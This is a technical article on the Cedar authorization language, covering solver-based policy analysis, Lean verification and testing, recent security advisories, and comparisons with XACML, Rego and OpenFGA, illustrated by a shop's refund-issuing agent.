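The ready-made checks look for conflicts and redundancy, but the shop may also have a rule that its policies must never break. The shop can write the rule as a separate policy set, used only for analysis, and check whether that set allows everything the real policies allow.

For example, the shop's owner wants every refund to be for an order with a known date from the last 90 days:

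```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when {
    resource has placedOn &&
    context.now.durationSince(resource.placedOn) <= duration("90d")
};
```

Suppose the real set contains `small-refunds` and the version of `old-orders` that first tests whether the date exists, which let the agent refund the undated lamp. The solver can then return a counterexample in which the agent makes a small refund on an order without a date, which the real set allows and the owner's rule does not. The safer `unless` version of `old-orders` removes this counterexample.

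This is a better test than a list of sample requests, because nobody has to think of the lamp in advance. However, someone does have to write the rule down correctly. The shop could keep such rules in a file and run the comparison whenever anyone changes a policy or the schema.

Cutler and colleagues show that a proof that two versions of a policy set are equivalent may no longer apply after the schema changes, even if the policies stay the same. Suppose a shop replaces a policy that covers `action in [Action::"issueRefund", Action::"applyDiscount"]` with two policies that each name one of those actions with `==`. The two versions are equivalent until the schema adds an action that belongs to one of these, such as `refundShipping` under `issueRefund`. The original policy would cover `refundShipping` because `in` also matches members of the listed actions, but the replacements would not because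 `==` matches only the named action.

### How long the checks take

Cutler and colleagues timed this kind of rewriting on three example applications: one modeled on Google Drive with five policies, one modeled on GitHub with eight, and their to-do-list application. They ran each comparison 50 times with the solver CVC5. The median time to translate and solve a correct rewriting was about 45 milliseconds for the Google Drive example, 61 for the GitHub example and 120 for the to-do list. Adding an action that made the rewriting wrong raised the times to about 55, 71 and 134 milliseconds, partly because the extra action required another solver call.

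Torlak later ran a demonstration tool on all eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The tool checked whether any policy always or never applied, whether one policy implied another and whether two were equivalent.

| Application | Policies | Queries | Total time (seconds) | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocumentCloud | 15 | 448 | 7 | 2 |
| GitHub | 9 | 224 | 2 | 0 |
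| HotelChains | 6 | 198 | 3 | 0 |
| SalesOrgs | 10 | 318 | 4 | 2 |
| StreamingService | 6 | 117 | 2 | 0 |
| TagsNRoles | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| TaxPreparer | 2 | 7 | under 1 | 0 |
| TinyTodo | 7 | 195 | 4 | 2 |

For every application, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve on a computer with a four-core processor. Several medians rounded to zero, probably because the compiler had simplified most of the formulas before the solver received them. The queries found policies that had no effect because others already covered the same requests. Cedar's developers wrote these example applications to teach the language, so the shop's employees would probably make such mistakes too.

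These policy sets are small. With a few dozen policies, the checks should be fast enough to run after every edit. With 1,000 policies, there would be up to 499,500 pairs to compare for each combination of principal, action and resource, although many pairs would concern different actions and need little work. Comparing an old policy set with a new one needs far fewer queries, but each formula is much larger. Neither set of measurements shows how the solver performs on 1,000 policies.

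Version 4.11.1 of Cedar's command-line tool limits the solver to 60 seconds when the user supplies the solver's location. It also checks only one combination of principal type, action and resource type per run, so anyone who uses it directly has to repeat each check for every combination.

### The limits of a proof

When the solver finds no solution to `allowed and a ≥ 500`, the shop's policies permit no customer refund of 500 dollars or more. This holds for customers who have not yet registered and for any tool call an attacker might get the model to make.

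"Every request" includes requests that the shop would never expect. Cedar's integers can be negative, so `small-refunds` permits a refund of minus 80 dollars, and the solver may use such an amount in a counterexample. The counterexample is valid because nothing in the schema or the policies rules out negative amounts. Given such a request, the refund tool might reject the number or charge Maria 80 dollars. The shop can stop `small-refunds` from permitting negative amounts by adding `context.amount > 0` to it.

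A proof can't establish that the shop chose the right rule. In the gold-tier example, the solver finds the conflict, but only the shop can decide whether to change the permit or the forbid. If the policy and the rule used to check it contain the same mistake, the proof still succeeds. Similarly, proving that a rewritten policy is equivalent to the original doesn't show that either is right. This matters when AWS uses the analysis to correct policies drafted by a language model, because a policy can be free of contradictions and still not be what the person asked for.

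A proof also cannot establish that the data are true. A proof that the agent never refunds final-sale orders does not help if the application fails to mark an order as final-sale. The discount rule has a similar weakness, because the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. The proof guarantees that the quantity in the request is at least 50, but the customer may be buying five items. The gateway or the discount tool would have to check the quantity against the actual order.

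The analysis also shares the validator's assumptions that the data fit the schema and that no entity is missing. Torlak explains that without the second assumption, missing entities could violate nearly every interesting property. Under the first assumption, if the schema requires an order date, the proof does not cover the undated lamp.

The analysis may leave out policies made from templates. Cedar's command-line tool warns that it ignores templates when it analyzes a policy set, and its analysis commands do not load the policies that an application has made from templates. Suppose the shop uses a template to give its support workers access to customer records. The tool could then confirm that the ordinary policies deny every customer lookup, even though the workers can look up customers. To include those permissions in the analysis, the shop would have to rewrite them as ordinary policies.

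Torlak's proofs also assume that the solver answers correctly, and a guarantee about the formulas protects the shop only if the engine it uses follows the same rules as the formal model.

Finally, each query covers one request at a time. The solver can prove that no single refund reaches 500 dollars, but the agent could still refund 80 dollars to the same customer 20 times. If the application supplies a count of earlier refunds, the proof depends on that count being correct.

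## How was Cedar itself checked for errors?

Suppose the solver proves that the shop's agent can never refund a final-sale order. The proof assumes that `in` finds every category an order belongs to. If the engine's code for `in` misses some, the engine will allow refunds that the solver proved impossible, and nobody reading the policies will see anything wrong. An early version of the engine implemented `in` incorrectly, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar*, but the developers fixed it before they released Cedar as open source.

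Cedar's developers try to prevent such errors with a method called verification-guided development. They write each core component twice. One version is a short formal model in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The other is the Rust code that applications run. The developers prove theorems about the model, then run both versions on millions of random inputs and compare the results. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, they release a new version of Cedar only when its model, proofs and tests are up to date.

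### Why there are two versions

The developers could have written Cedar entirely in Lean, which can compile to C, and proved the shipped program correct. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and debugging might mean reading machine-generated C. C also does little to prevent memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

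A more recent case supports that last concern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes running random inputs through a verified Lean version of zlib, a compression library. The inputs exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need, which the proofs about the library did not cover. Such a fault could disrupt Cedar's tests, but it would not affect the shop, whose engine is written in Rust.

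Another option was to prove the Rust code itself correct. Disselkoen and colleagues judged that the tools for this could not handle much of Rust's standard library and would have made programmers write less natural code. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) presents two of those tools, Verus and Aeneas, as possible ways to write such proofs, but Cedar still relies on comparing the Rust code with the model.

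Developers of another authorization engine at Amazon did prove that the program they shipped meets its specification. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how they replaced a Java engine with a new one written in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, and then compiled it to Java. They still tested it against about 10¹⁵ samples from real use, because the proof could not show that the specification matched the behavior existing customers relied on.

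### What the theorems rule out

Cedar's authorizer combines the results of the policies. Apart from some bookkeeping, its Lean model restates Cedar's decision rule. To prove that a forbid overrides every permit, the developers assume that some forbid applies and replace the call to the authorizer with its definition. The definition allows a request only if no forbid applies, so the decision is deny. The Lean proof has one command for each of these three steps.

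The main theorems each rule out a different kind of error in the model:

| Theorem | Example of an error it rules out |
|---|---|
| Default deny | The shop has no refund policy, but the engine allows a refund |
| Forbid overrides permit | A new permit for gold customers cancels the ban on final-sale refunds |
| Order independence | Moving or duplicating a policy changes a decision |
| Sound slicing | The engine fails to fetch a forbid that applies to the request |
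| Validator soundness | A policy passes validation, then drops out of a decision because of a type error |
| Termination | A policy keeps the engine running forever |
| Correctness of the symbolic compiler | The formula for a policy denies a refund that the policy itself allows |

The theorems about decisions have short proofs because the authorizer is simple. Proving the validator sound took 18 person-days and 4,686 lines, because the proof has to cover every kind of expression a policy can contain.

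The symbolic compiler was even harder to verify. Torlak had to prove that a policy and the formula compiled from it always give matching results, including when the policy raises an error. Torlak split this into two properties to prove.

The first property is that the compiler gives the same answer as the engine when the input has no unknowns. If the compiler translates `context.amount < 500` and the amount is given as 80, it must produce true, as the engine does. The second property is that filling in the unknowns before translation gives the same result as filling them in afterwards. If the compiler translates the condition to `a < 500` and someone then replaces `a` with 80, the result must again be true. Together, the two properties connect any solution the solver finds to what the engine would do with the same values. Once Torlak had proved both, the proof of the compiler's correctness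 took four lines.

The models for Cedar Analysis have 2,239 lines and took 158 hours to write, while their proofs have 21,747 lines and took 505 hours. Torlak later used these models and proofs to build five analyses, such as the check that a policy set denies everything, and proved the analyses sound and complete in one working day.

### From Dafny to Lean

Cedar's first formal model was written in Dafny. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (Hietala, 2023) reports that the model had about 2,800 lines, with another 2,700 lines of proofs. Dafny uses an SMT solver for much of the reasoning, so a person can sometimes state a theorem and leave its proof empty, as Hietala did for the rule that forbid policies override permit policies. Lean proofs usually need more explicit steps.

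AWS gives three reasons for adopting Lean anyway. Lean programs run quickly, which allows more tests each night. Lean has large libraries of existing proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, so Cedar's developers can use other people's proofs without trusting them. Measurements by Disselkoen and colleagues support the speed claim. The Lean authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds per test, against 10 for the Rust version, probably because the Rust version does more work to produce helpful messages.

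Torlak had a poor experience with an attempt to prove the symbolic compiler correct in Dafny. It produced about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and the proof broke easily and had no pieces that could be used for other components. Torlak attributes this to tackling the whole theorem at once, which could have caused the same trouble in Lean, so the experience is little evidence about Dafny itself.

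Lean accepts a recursive function, one that calls itself, only with a proof that the calls eventually stop. Lean's standard sets and maps did not work with Cedar's nested values under this rule, so the developers had to build their own.

Disselkoen and colleagues give these sizes for 2024, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust code | Rust tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – | – |
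| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 | 7,061 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 | 9,798 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 | 3,599 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 | 20,458 |

The whole model is short enough for an outsider to read, while reading all the Rust code would be hard. But the model doesn't cover the parser, which turns policy text into the structure that the engine evaluates and makes up about a quarter of the Rust code in the table. The developers knew of no suitable Lean library for modeling the parser and were unsure what they could usefully prove about it. They also count 31,391 lines of Rust code outside these components.

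New features add to the work. Extending the model and its proofs to dates and times took 26 person-days, partly because the developers had to resolve ambiguities in the proposal. The symbolic compiler and its proofs took another eight.

### Generating useful random tests

Random testing works badly if the policy, the data and the request are unrelated. A random policy might read `placedOn` from an order that does not exist. The Rust code and the model would both report an error, and the test would never reach the code that compares dates.

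Cedar's main test generator therefore starts with a random schema. It then creates entities that fit the schema, and policies and requests that use those entities correctly. For the shop, it could produce a schema with dated orders, an order from May and a policy that checks the order's age.

Such well-formed policies rarely raise errors, so a second generator uses names from the schema but may combine them wrongly, for example by comparing a date with a team. The testing tool records which parts of the code have run and favors inputs that reach new parts. The developers hoped this would lead the second generator to well-formed policies too, so that they could drop the first. But the first generator still reached more of the main logic and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

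Even with the first generator, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just `true` or `false`. The developers added a third generator, which builds expressions of every type, and just 9.7% of its Boolean expressions were these constants. The earlier generators could already make every line of the relevant code run, which shows that line coverage is a poor measure of test quality.

In 2024, each kind of test ran for six hours a day on four virtual processors. The developers chose six hours arbitrarily, but by the end of a run the tests were reaching little new code. Hietala put the total at about 100 million tests a night in 2023, and Pant gives the same figure for 2026. The developers save a small selection of the generated inputs and rerun them whenever someone changes the code.

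One group of the 2024 tests compared the two authorizers on a single policy with conditions, and another compared them on several policies without conditions. Neither group covered a permit and a forbid that both have conditions, like the shop's `small-refunds` and `old-orders`. The risk from this gap is probably small, because the authorizer only combines results that the evaluator has already produced.

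### The bugs that proofs and tests found

By 2024, the developers had found 21 bugs through random testing and four through proofs, all four in the validator. They found one of the four because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates, and they could not complete that proof for the validator, which would never finish on certain inputs. In a service that validates policies as customers submit them, a policy that triggered the bug could have kept the validator running indefinitely. Random testing missed this bug because the generators were extremely unlikely to produce an input that triggered it.

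Testing found one bug in a function that measured the length of a piece of text in an unreleased version of Cedar. The Rust code and the model gave different answers because "length" has several meanings. The letter "é" normally takes up two bytes but counts as one character, and some emoji consist of several characters that a reader sees as one. Both versions followed a reasonable definition, so no proof about either would have exposed the problem. The developers removed the function because they thought it would confuse people more than help them.

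Four of the six disagreements between the authorizers concerned network addresses. For example, the Rust code accepted octal (base-eight) numbers, and the model did not. Some software reads `010` as octal, which makes it eight instead of ten. A policy that limits large refunds to the shop's office network could then check a different address from the one the firewall used. After testing exposed a fault in the third-party package that read these addresses, the developers wrote their own replacement.

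Comparing the Rust code with the model found only ten of the 21 bugs. Property-based tests, which check that the Rust code by itself obeys some rule, found the other 11. One such test writes a generated policy out as text, reads it back and checks that nothing has changed. It found six bugs, including one in how the parser read the patterns that `like` uses. Some of the 21 bugs were minor, such as two in which the program that formats policy text deleted comments.

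Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three, including the faulty `in` and the endless validation, appeared only with inputs that the generators did not produce. Another three involved functions that the tests never called. In one of these, the validator incorrectly checked policies made from templates. The remaining three involved malformed policies or schemas. The policy generators could not have found these because they build a policy's structure and then turn it into text, so the text always follows Cedar's grammar.

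Later proofs also exposed subtle mistakes made during development of the symbolic compiler. Torlak reports that the compiler's heavy simplification of formulas and its handling of errors caused them.

### What users still have to trust

The developers proved theorems about the Lean model, and only testing connects that model to the Rust engine that decides the shop's refunds. AWS therefore overstates the result when it describes Cedar's decisions as "provably correct". If the Rust code mishandled just one of the 2⁶⁴ possible refund amounts, tests of 100 million amounts chosen uniformly at random each night would find the error about once in 184 billion nights. Real faults are usually easier to find because they tend to affect many inputs or a separate branch of the code, which the testing tool would try to reach.

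There is weaker evidence that the parser is correct because there is no model to compare it with. Printing a policy as text and parsing it again can expose a parsing error, unless the printer and parser share the same mistake. The developers also gave the parser random bytes to see whether it would crash. This found nothing, although certain malformed policies discovered in other ways did crash the parser.

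Users of Cedar Analysis also have to trust the SMT solver and the 566 lines of unproved Lean code that communicate with it. The analysis service that AWS runs is a Rust version of Torlak's Lean programs. Like the engine, it is linked to the proofs by testing, and daily random tests compare the Rust and Lean versions.

The theorems about Cedar don't cover the application code that supplies data to the engine and chooses which action the engine checks, even if Cedar's own developers wrote that code.

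### Security advisories

The security advisories published in 2026 concern a Java library, a component for web servers and a separate version of Cedar in Go. None describes a fault in the Rust engine. This fits the extra checking the engine receives, but it is weak evidence, because an advisory appears only after someone has found and reported a fault.

CedarJava lets Java applications use the Rust engine. It sends requests as JSON, a common text format for data, and marks references to entities with the label `__entity`. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes how an attacker could misuse this label. Suppose the shop lets customers add their own labels to an order and passes them to the engine in the context. If a fraudster used `__entity` as a label, the engine would read the data as a reference to an entity the fraudster had chosen, such as the supervisors' team. This could affect a decision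 only if a policy's condition used the customers' labels. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

The comparison between Rust and Lean could not have caught this mistake, because it occurs before the engine receives the request. A test that sent random Java data to the engine and checked what arrived could have caught it, but only if the test's generator deliberately included the reserved labels. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50975* recommends updating the library and checking requests against the schema, which would catch an entity where the schema expects something else.

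A second flaw in CedarJava affects programs that build policies by joining pieces of text, a practice Cedar's developers warn against. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55773 Detail* (2026), a function that turns values into policy text did not escape quotation marks. If the shop inserted a customer's name into a permit this way, a "name" containing a quotation mark and `|| true` could make the permit apply to everyone. Similarly, `&& false` could disable a forbid. The developers' write-and-read-back test for the Rust parser would probably have found this flaw quickly, since a random name containing a quotation mark is enough to expose it.

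The third flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55771* (2026), is that the same library compares identifiers incorrectly. Mondoo's *GHSA-4r9r-4425-74p7* explains that the flaw does not affect Cedar's decisions, which the engine makes in Rust, but could mislead an application that compares identifiers itself. The developers have fixed all three flaws.

The web component is an enforcement point for Express, a framework for web servers. It translates each web request into a Cedar action and sends it to the engine for a decision. Suppose only supervisors may list all customers at `/customers`, while any signed-in worker may open one record at `/customers/{id}`. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) explains that a worker could request `/customers/?x=1`. The component would treat `?x=1` as a customer's identifier and send the engine a request to open one record. The engine would correctly allow that,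 but Express ignores everything after the question mark when it matches a request to a page, so it would return the full list.

No proof about the engine could have prevented this flaw, because the engine correctly evaluated the wrong request. Differential testing could have found it if the developers had compared the action the component selected with the page Express selected. Version 0.3.0 fixes the flaw.

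The Go version of Cedar evaluates policies with its own code, so a mistake there can change the meaning of a policy. Aikido (2026), a security company, reports that the Go version applied time-zone offsets in the wrong direction. A time marked as five hours ahead of universal time would be wrong by ten hours, enough to allow a refund just after the 90-day limit. Comparing the Go code with the Lean model would probably have exposed this bug almost immediately, because nearly any date with an offset would have given a different result. Aikido also reports that the Go version treated ordinary records with the fields `type` and `id` as entity references and dropped their other fields. An attacker who could supply such a record might remove information that a forbid policy needed.

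## How does Cedar differ from XACML and other policy languages?

Programmers were writing permission rules in separate policy languages long before Cedar. OASIS, an industry standards organization, adopted version 1.0 of the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) in 2003. Version 3.0 followed in January 2013, and OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) adds corrections.

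XACML's designers wanted one language for all of a large company's security rules. Several departments write these rules, and mail servers, websites and remote-access systems each enforce some of them. To suit all these departments and systems, XACML lets policy authors choose how to resolve conflicts and handle errors, while Cedar fixes one method for everyone.

### Rules, policies and policy sets

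The smallest unit in XACML is a rule, which is roughly what Cedar calls a policy. A rule has an effect, Permit or Deny. It can also have a target, which selects requests by comparing their attributes with fixed values, and a condition, which adds another true-or-false test.

An XACML policy is a group of rules with a combining algorithm, a procedure that turns the rules' separate results into one. A policy set combines policies, or other policy sets, in the same way. Each level can have its own target and algorithm, whereas Cedar has no such levels. In XACML, the shop could keep its refund rules in one policy and its email rules in another, then put both in a policy set for the agent.

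An XACML engine returns one of four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule covers the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents it from evaluating the request. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point, which handle these decisions differently. A deny-biased enforcement point allows a request only if the decision is Permit, while a permit-biased one blocks a request only if the decision is Deny. The standard does not define how the basic kind handles NotApplicable or Indeterminate.

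The shop's request to refund a 600-dollar coffee machine matches no rule, so the decision is NotApplicable. A permit-biased enforcement point would pay the refund. XACML therefore allows default deny but does not require it.

### One email rule in both languages

Suppose the agent may send email only to addresses at the shop. In Cedar, the rule is:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"sendEmail",
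    resource
)
when { context.recipient like "*@shop.example" };
```

The XACML version below replaces the beginnings of long identifiers with dots. Written out, the first is `urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:function:string-equal`.

```
<Rule RuleId="shop-email" Effect="Permit">
  <Target><AnyOf><AllOf>
    <Match MatchId="...:string-equal">
      <AttributeValue DataType="...#string"
        >sendEmail</AttributeValue>
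      <AttributeDesignator MustBePresent="true"
        Category="...:action"
        AttributeId="...:action-id"
        DataType="...#string"/>
    </Match>
    <Match MatchId="...:rfc822Name-match">
      <AttributeValue DataType="...#string"
        >shop.example</AttributeValue>
      <AttributeDesignator MustBePresent="true"
        Category="...:resource"
        AttributeId="recipient"
        DataType="...:rfc822Name"/>
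    </Match>
  </AllOf></AnyOf></Target>
</Rule>
```

The rule also needs an enclosing policy. Policy authors can write XACML in ALFA, the Abbreviated Language for Authorization, instead of XML. Cutler and colleagues consider ALFA more readable.

XACML policies are long partly because each mention of an attribute states its data type. When someone writes a policy, a tool can therefore check that every function receives the right kind of value. But Cutler and colleagues found no XACML validator that checks policies against a schema, as Cedar's does. If a policy's author misspelled `recipient`, the engine would probably treat the attribute as missing from every request.

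The two rules also differ in meaning. An XACML attribute can have several values, and a match in a target succeeds if any one of them matches. If a fraudster persuaded the agent to send one message to both `help@shop.example` and an outside address, the XACML rule would permit it. XACML has functions for testing several values together, so the shop could require every address to match.

In Cedar, the schema would declare `recipient` as a single string. That leaves a similar gap, because a list such as `thief@other.example, help@shop.example` also ends in `@shop.example`. The email tool would have to accept only one address per call. Cedar has no loop for checking each address in a set against a pattern, so the enforcement point would have to make five requests to send a message to five people.

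### Settling a conflict between two rules

Suppose the shop translates `small-refunds` into a Permit rule and `old-orders` into a Deny rule. Both apply to the 80-dollar toaster that Maria ordered 153 days ago. The Deny prevails under the deny-overrides algorithm, the Permit prevails under permit-overrides, and whichever rule comes first in the policy prevails under first-applicable.

The table shows the results for the four refunds from earlier. The lamp is the order with no date.

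| Refund | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable, Permit rule first | First-applicable, Deny rule first | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Allow |
| Coffee machine | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny |
| Toaster | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Lamp | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate | Allow |

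This choice can be useful. For example, first-applicable suits a list of exceptions followed by a general rule. In Cedar, though, the shop's owner can tell from the forbid alone that the agent will not refund the toaster. To learn the same thing from a Deny rule in XACML, she also has to know the combining algorithm of the policy that contains the rule and of every policy set that contains that policy, and some of those algorithms may be ones a company defined itself.

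### How a missing order date affects the decision

When a request lacks an attribute that an XACML engine needs, the engine queries a component called the context handler, which can search other systems. If the context handler cannot find the lamp's order date either, the outcome depends on a setting called `MustBePresent`. Cedar's engine never looks up missing attributes.

If the setting is true, as the table assumes, the missing date makes the Deny rule's condition Indeterminate. The rule's result is then Indeterminate{D}, meaning it could have produced a Deny but not a Permit. Deny-overrides combines one Permit with this possible Deny and returns Indeterminate. A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses the refund, whereas Cedar skips the forbid policy that caused the error and allows the refund.

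Errors in Permit rules have less effect. If one Permit rule fails but another applies, deny-overrides still returns Permit as long as no Deny rule applies or fails. XACML's approach thus falls between ignoring every faulty rule and refusing every request that causes an error. A faulty Deny rule could still stop all refunds, which is part of what worried Cedar's developers.

The engine's response can also identify the missing attribute. The shop's enforcement point could then look up the lamp's date in the older software and resubmit the request.

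If `MustBePresent` is false, the engine treats a missing attribute as an empty collection. For example, if a Deny rule's target matches orders in the category "final-sale" but the application leaves the category out, the match is false. The rule then does not apply, and the agent can refund the order without any error. Policy writers can make the same mistake in Cedar by misplacing the check for whether an attribute exists.

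The shop can get a definite answer to every request by combining its rules at two levels. It puts both refund rules in a policy that uses deny-overrides, then puts that policy in a policy set that uses deny-unless-permit, which returns Deny unless the policy returns Permit. The kettle gets a Permit and the other three refunds get a Deny, so this is stricter than Cedar about the lamp. But if the shop applied deny-unless-permit directly to the two rules, the agent would refund both the toaster and the lamp, because a Permit from either rule is enough.

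### Obligations and other strengths of XACML

An XACML decision can include obligations, which are operations the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision, and advice, which is information it may ignore. The shop could permit a refund with an obligation to notify the finance team. If the enforcement point cannot interpret the obligation or send the notice, it must refuse the refund.

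Cedar has no equivalent. The shop could add an annotation such as `@notify("finance")` to a permit and program its enforcement point to look for it in the policies that determined each decision. But Cedar wouldn't require another enforcement point to check for the annotation, so that one could pay the refund without notifying anyone.

Obligations have two weaknesses. XACML 3.0 defines no standard ones, so policy authors and the developers of each enforcement point have to agree on what each obligation means. The engine may also omit some obligations, because ordinary deny-overrides lets it evaluate rules in any order and stop at the first Deny, without returning the obligations of other Deny rules. A policy author who needs a predictable result has to choose the ordered version of the algorithm. OASIS's *Two XACML Committee Specifications approved* describes a January 2024 specification that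 uses obligations for separation of duties, under which, for example, the person who requests a large refund should not also approve it.

An XACML request can describe several parties acting in different capacities. The shop could list both Maria and the agent, each with their own attributes, and write rules about either. A Cedar request has one principal, so if that is Maria, the application has to describe the agent elsewhere, such as in the context.

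A company that uses XACML also depends less on any one supplier. The standard specifies what a conforming engine must return, and OASIS lists more than a dozen engines and tools from companies and universities, although several are old or unfinished. Cedar is open source and a neutral foundation now hosts it, but Amazon's engineers designed the language and wrote most of the tools described here.

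### What Margrave could prove about XACML policies

Researchers were comparing versions of XACML policies almost two decades before Cedar became public. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool that checks whether a policy satisfies a stated property or shows how two versions differ.

Margrave turns each pair of an attribute and a value, such as "role is student" or "action is assign", into a yes-or-no variable. It then builds a decision diagram, which tests the variables one after another and ends in permit, deny or not applicable. The diagram stores identical parts only once and skips tests that don't affect the result. To check that students can never assign final grades, Margrave searches the permitted requests for any in which a student assigns a final grade. In the worst case, the diagram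 grows exponentially with the number of variables, but according to Fisler and colleagues it usually stays much smaller.

In one of their examples, the policy let students receive grades and faculty assign them. Margrave reported that a student could assign a grade. Because an XACML attribute can have several values, the student could ask to "receive" and "assign" in one request, and the permission to receive covered both. The same feature let the shop's agent add an outside address to an email.

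To compare two versions of a policy, Margrave builds a chart with 16 possible endings, one for each pair of old and new results. Fisler and colleagues tried this on a careless edit that gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. The comparison listed eight combinations that the new policy permitted and the old one did not, four of them involving final grades. A full list gives a policy's author more information than Cedar Analysis, which provides a label and a single counterexample. Margrave can list every difference because its variables have only two values, while a Cedar request may contain any 64-bit number.

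Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on Continue, a program that several academic conferences had used to manage paper reviews. Its policy needed 50 variables and took about two seconds to load. Checking each of 12 properties took less than a millisecond, and comparing two versions of the policy took two milliseconds. The checks reported several errors. Some came from the way the researchers had modeled the policy, but others appeared to be real bugs.

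Margrave achieved this speed on only part of XACML. It didn't support complex conditions, requests with several subjects, resource hierarchies, the Indeterminate decision, or data types such as numbers and dates. It therefore couldn't have proved that the shop's forbid on refunds under 500 dollars overrides its permit for those under 100, or found the problem with the undated lamp.

Later tools covered other parts of the language:

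- Hughes and Bultan (2008) translated a different subset into formulas with only true-or-false variables. Cutler and colleagues judge that translation neither sound nor complete.
- *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* presents a version of Margrave based on first-order logic, which favors expressiveness over speed and looks for example scenarios instead of proofs.
- FACPL, from the University of Florence, translates XACML 3.0 policies into its own language. According to OASIS, its analysis covers missing attributes that could lead to unexpected decisions, which is the lamp's problem.

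Analyzing all of XACML would be much harder than analyzing all of Cedar. Unlike Cedar, XACML has regular expressions, can search inside XML documents, and lets users add new functions and combining algorithms. A solver cannot analyze a custom function unless someone translates it into logic. Cedar's developers could translate their whole language because it has a small, fixed set of operations.

### The successor to XACML 3.0

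The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, published its own edition, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1*, in April 2024. The OASIS committee is working on a larger change. Its draft of February 18, 2026, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, keeps XACML's basic model but separates it from XML.

Under this plan, XACML continues as the XML form of the new language, defined in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026). *JSON Representation of ACAL Version 1.0 (JACAL)* (2026), also from OASIS, defines a JSON form. In *Help Guide the Next Generation of XACML*, OASIS also promises a form in YAML, a format many programmers use for configuration files.

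An OASIS draft dated September 2024 would simplify XACML. It merges policies with policy sets, allows short names in place of the long identifiers, and replaces the nested `AnyOf`, `AllOf` and `Match` elements with a single expression. These changes would make the shop's email rule considerably shorter. But the committee also aims to make the language more expressive, which could make it harder to analyze.

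### Rego, OpenFGA and AWS's own policies

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. It is based on Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Rego has no built-in permit or forbid, so policy writers define what "allow" means and how to settle conflicts. The shop could write a Rego rule that searches every item in an order, whereas Cedar leaves that search to the application.

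Cutler and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this freedom. Readers have to work out each author's conventions. Evaluation time grows exponentially in the worst case, although typical policies are much faster, and a small change to a rule can slow evaluation unexpectedly. No procedure can always determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so Cutler and colleagues expect an analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build. Their argument is about Datalog in general, so a tool might still handle a simple subset of Rego.

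OpenFGA is an open-source system based on Zanzibar, which Google uses to manage permissions in its cloud products. It derives permissions from relationships. The shop could let support workers view a customer's record if they belong to the team that looks after that customer:

```
type customer_record
  relations
    define support_team: [team]
    define can_view: member from support_team
```

The application separately stores facts such as which team looks after Maria's record and who belongs to that team. This suits a shop with many teams and records. But Cutler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Zanzibar design does not support attribute-based rules, so the shop would need something else to enforce its 500-dollar limit. They knew of no deep analysis for such systems, though they thought a solver with a theory of relations might make one possible.

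AWS's IAM policies, like Cedar's, specify principals, actions and resources. But IAM policies protect resources in AWS's cloud, such as stored files and databases, and customers cannot add types such as `Order`. The shop could use IAM to keep the agent away from its customer database, and Cedar to limit the refunds.

A solver can also help analyze policies in a language that wasn't designed for solver-based analysis, such as IAM's. Cutler and colleagues credit Backes and colleagues (2018) with the first such analysis of IAM policies, which looked for misconfigurations. Eiers and colleagues later used model counting, which counts the solutions of a formula, to measure how permissive a policy is. Cedar Analysis has no such measure, and Cutler and colleagues suggest adding one. They also say that none of the earlier analyses had an encoding that was both sound and complete.

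The table summarizes these differences, mostly as Cutler and colleagues judge them.

| Language | Rules it suits | Worst-case evaluation time | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Roles, attributes and relationships | Quadratic | Sound and complete for the whole language |
| XACML | Roles and attributes, with obligations | Polynomial | Parts of the language |
| Rego | Almost any rule | Exponential | Difficult in general |
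| OpenFGA | Roles and relationships | Linear | Basic validation only |
| IAM | Access to AWS resources | Not rated | Solver-based, but not both sound and complete |

### How fast the engines are

Cutler and colleagues compared the speed of Cedar, OpenFGA and Rego on the same three applications they used to time Cedar's analysis. The Google Drive and GitHub examples came from OpenFGA. For each application size, they generated 200 random datasets and 500 requests per dataset. They also confirmed that all three engines gave the same answers.

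Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, measured by median time and averaged over all application sizes. The Google Drive example shows how the times changed as the application grew from five each of users, groups, documents and folders to 50 of each. All times are in microseconds.

| Engine | Median with 5 of each | Median with 50 of each | Time within which 99% of requests finished, with 50 of each |
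|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | Under 10 |
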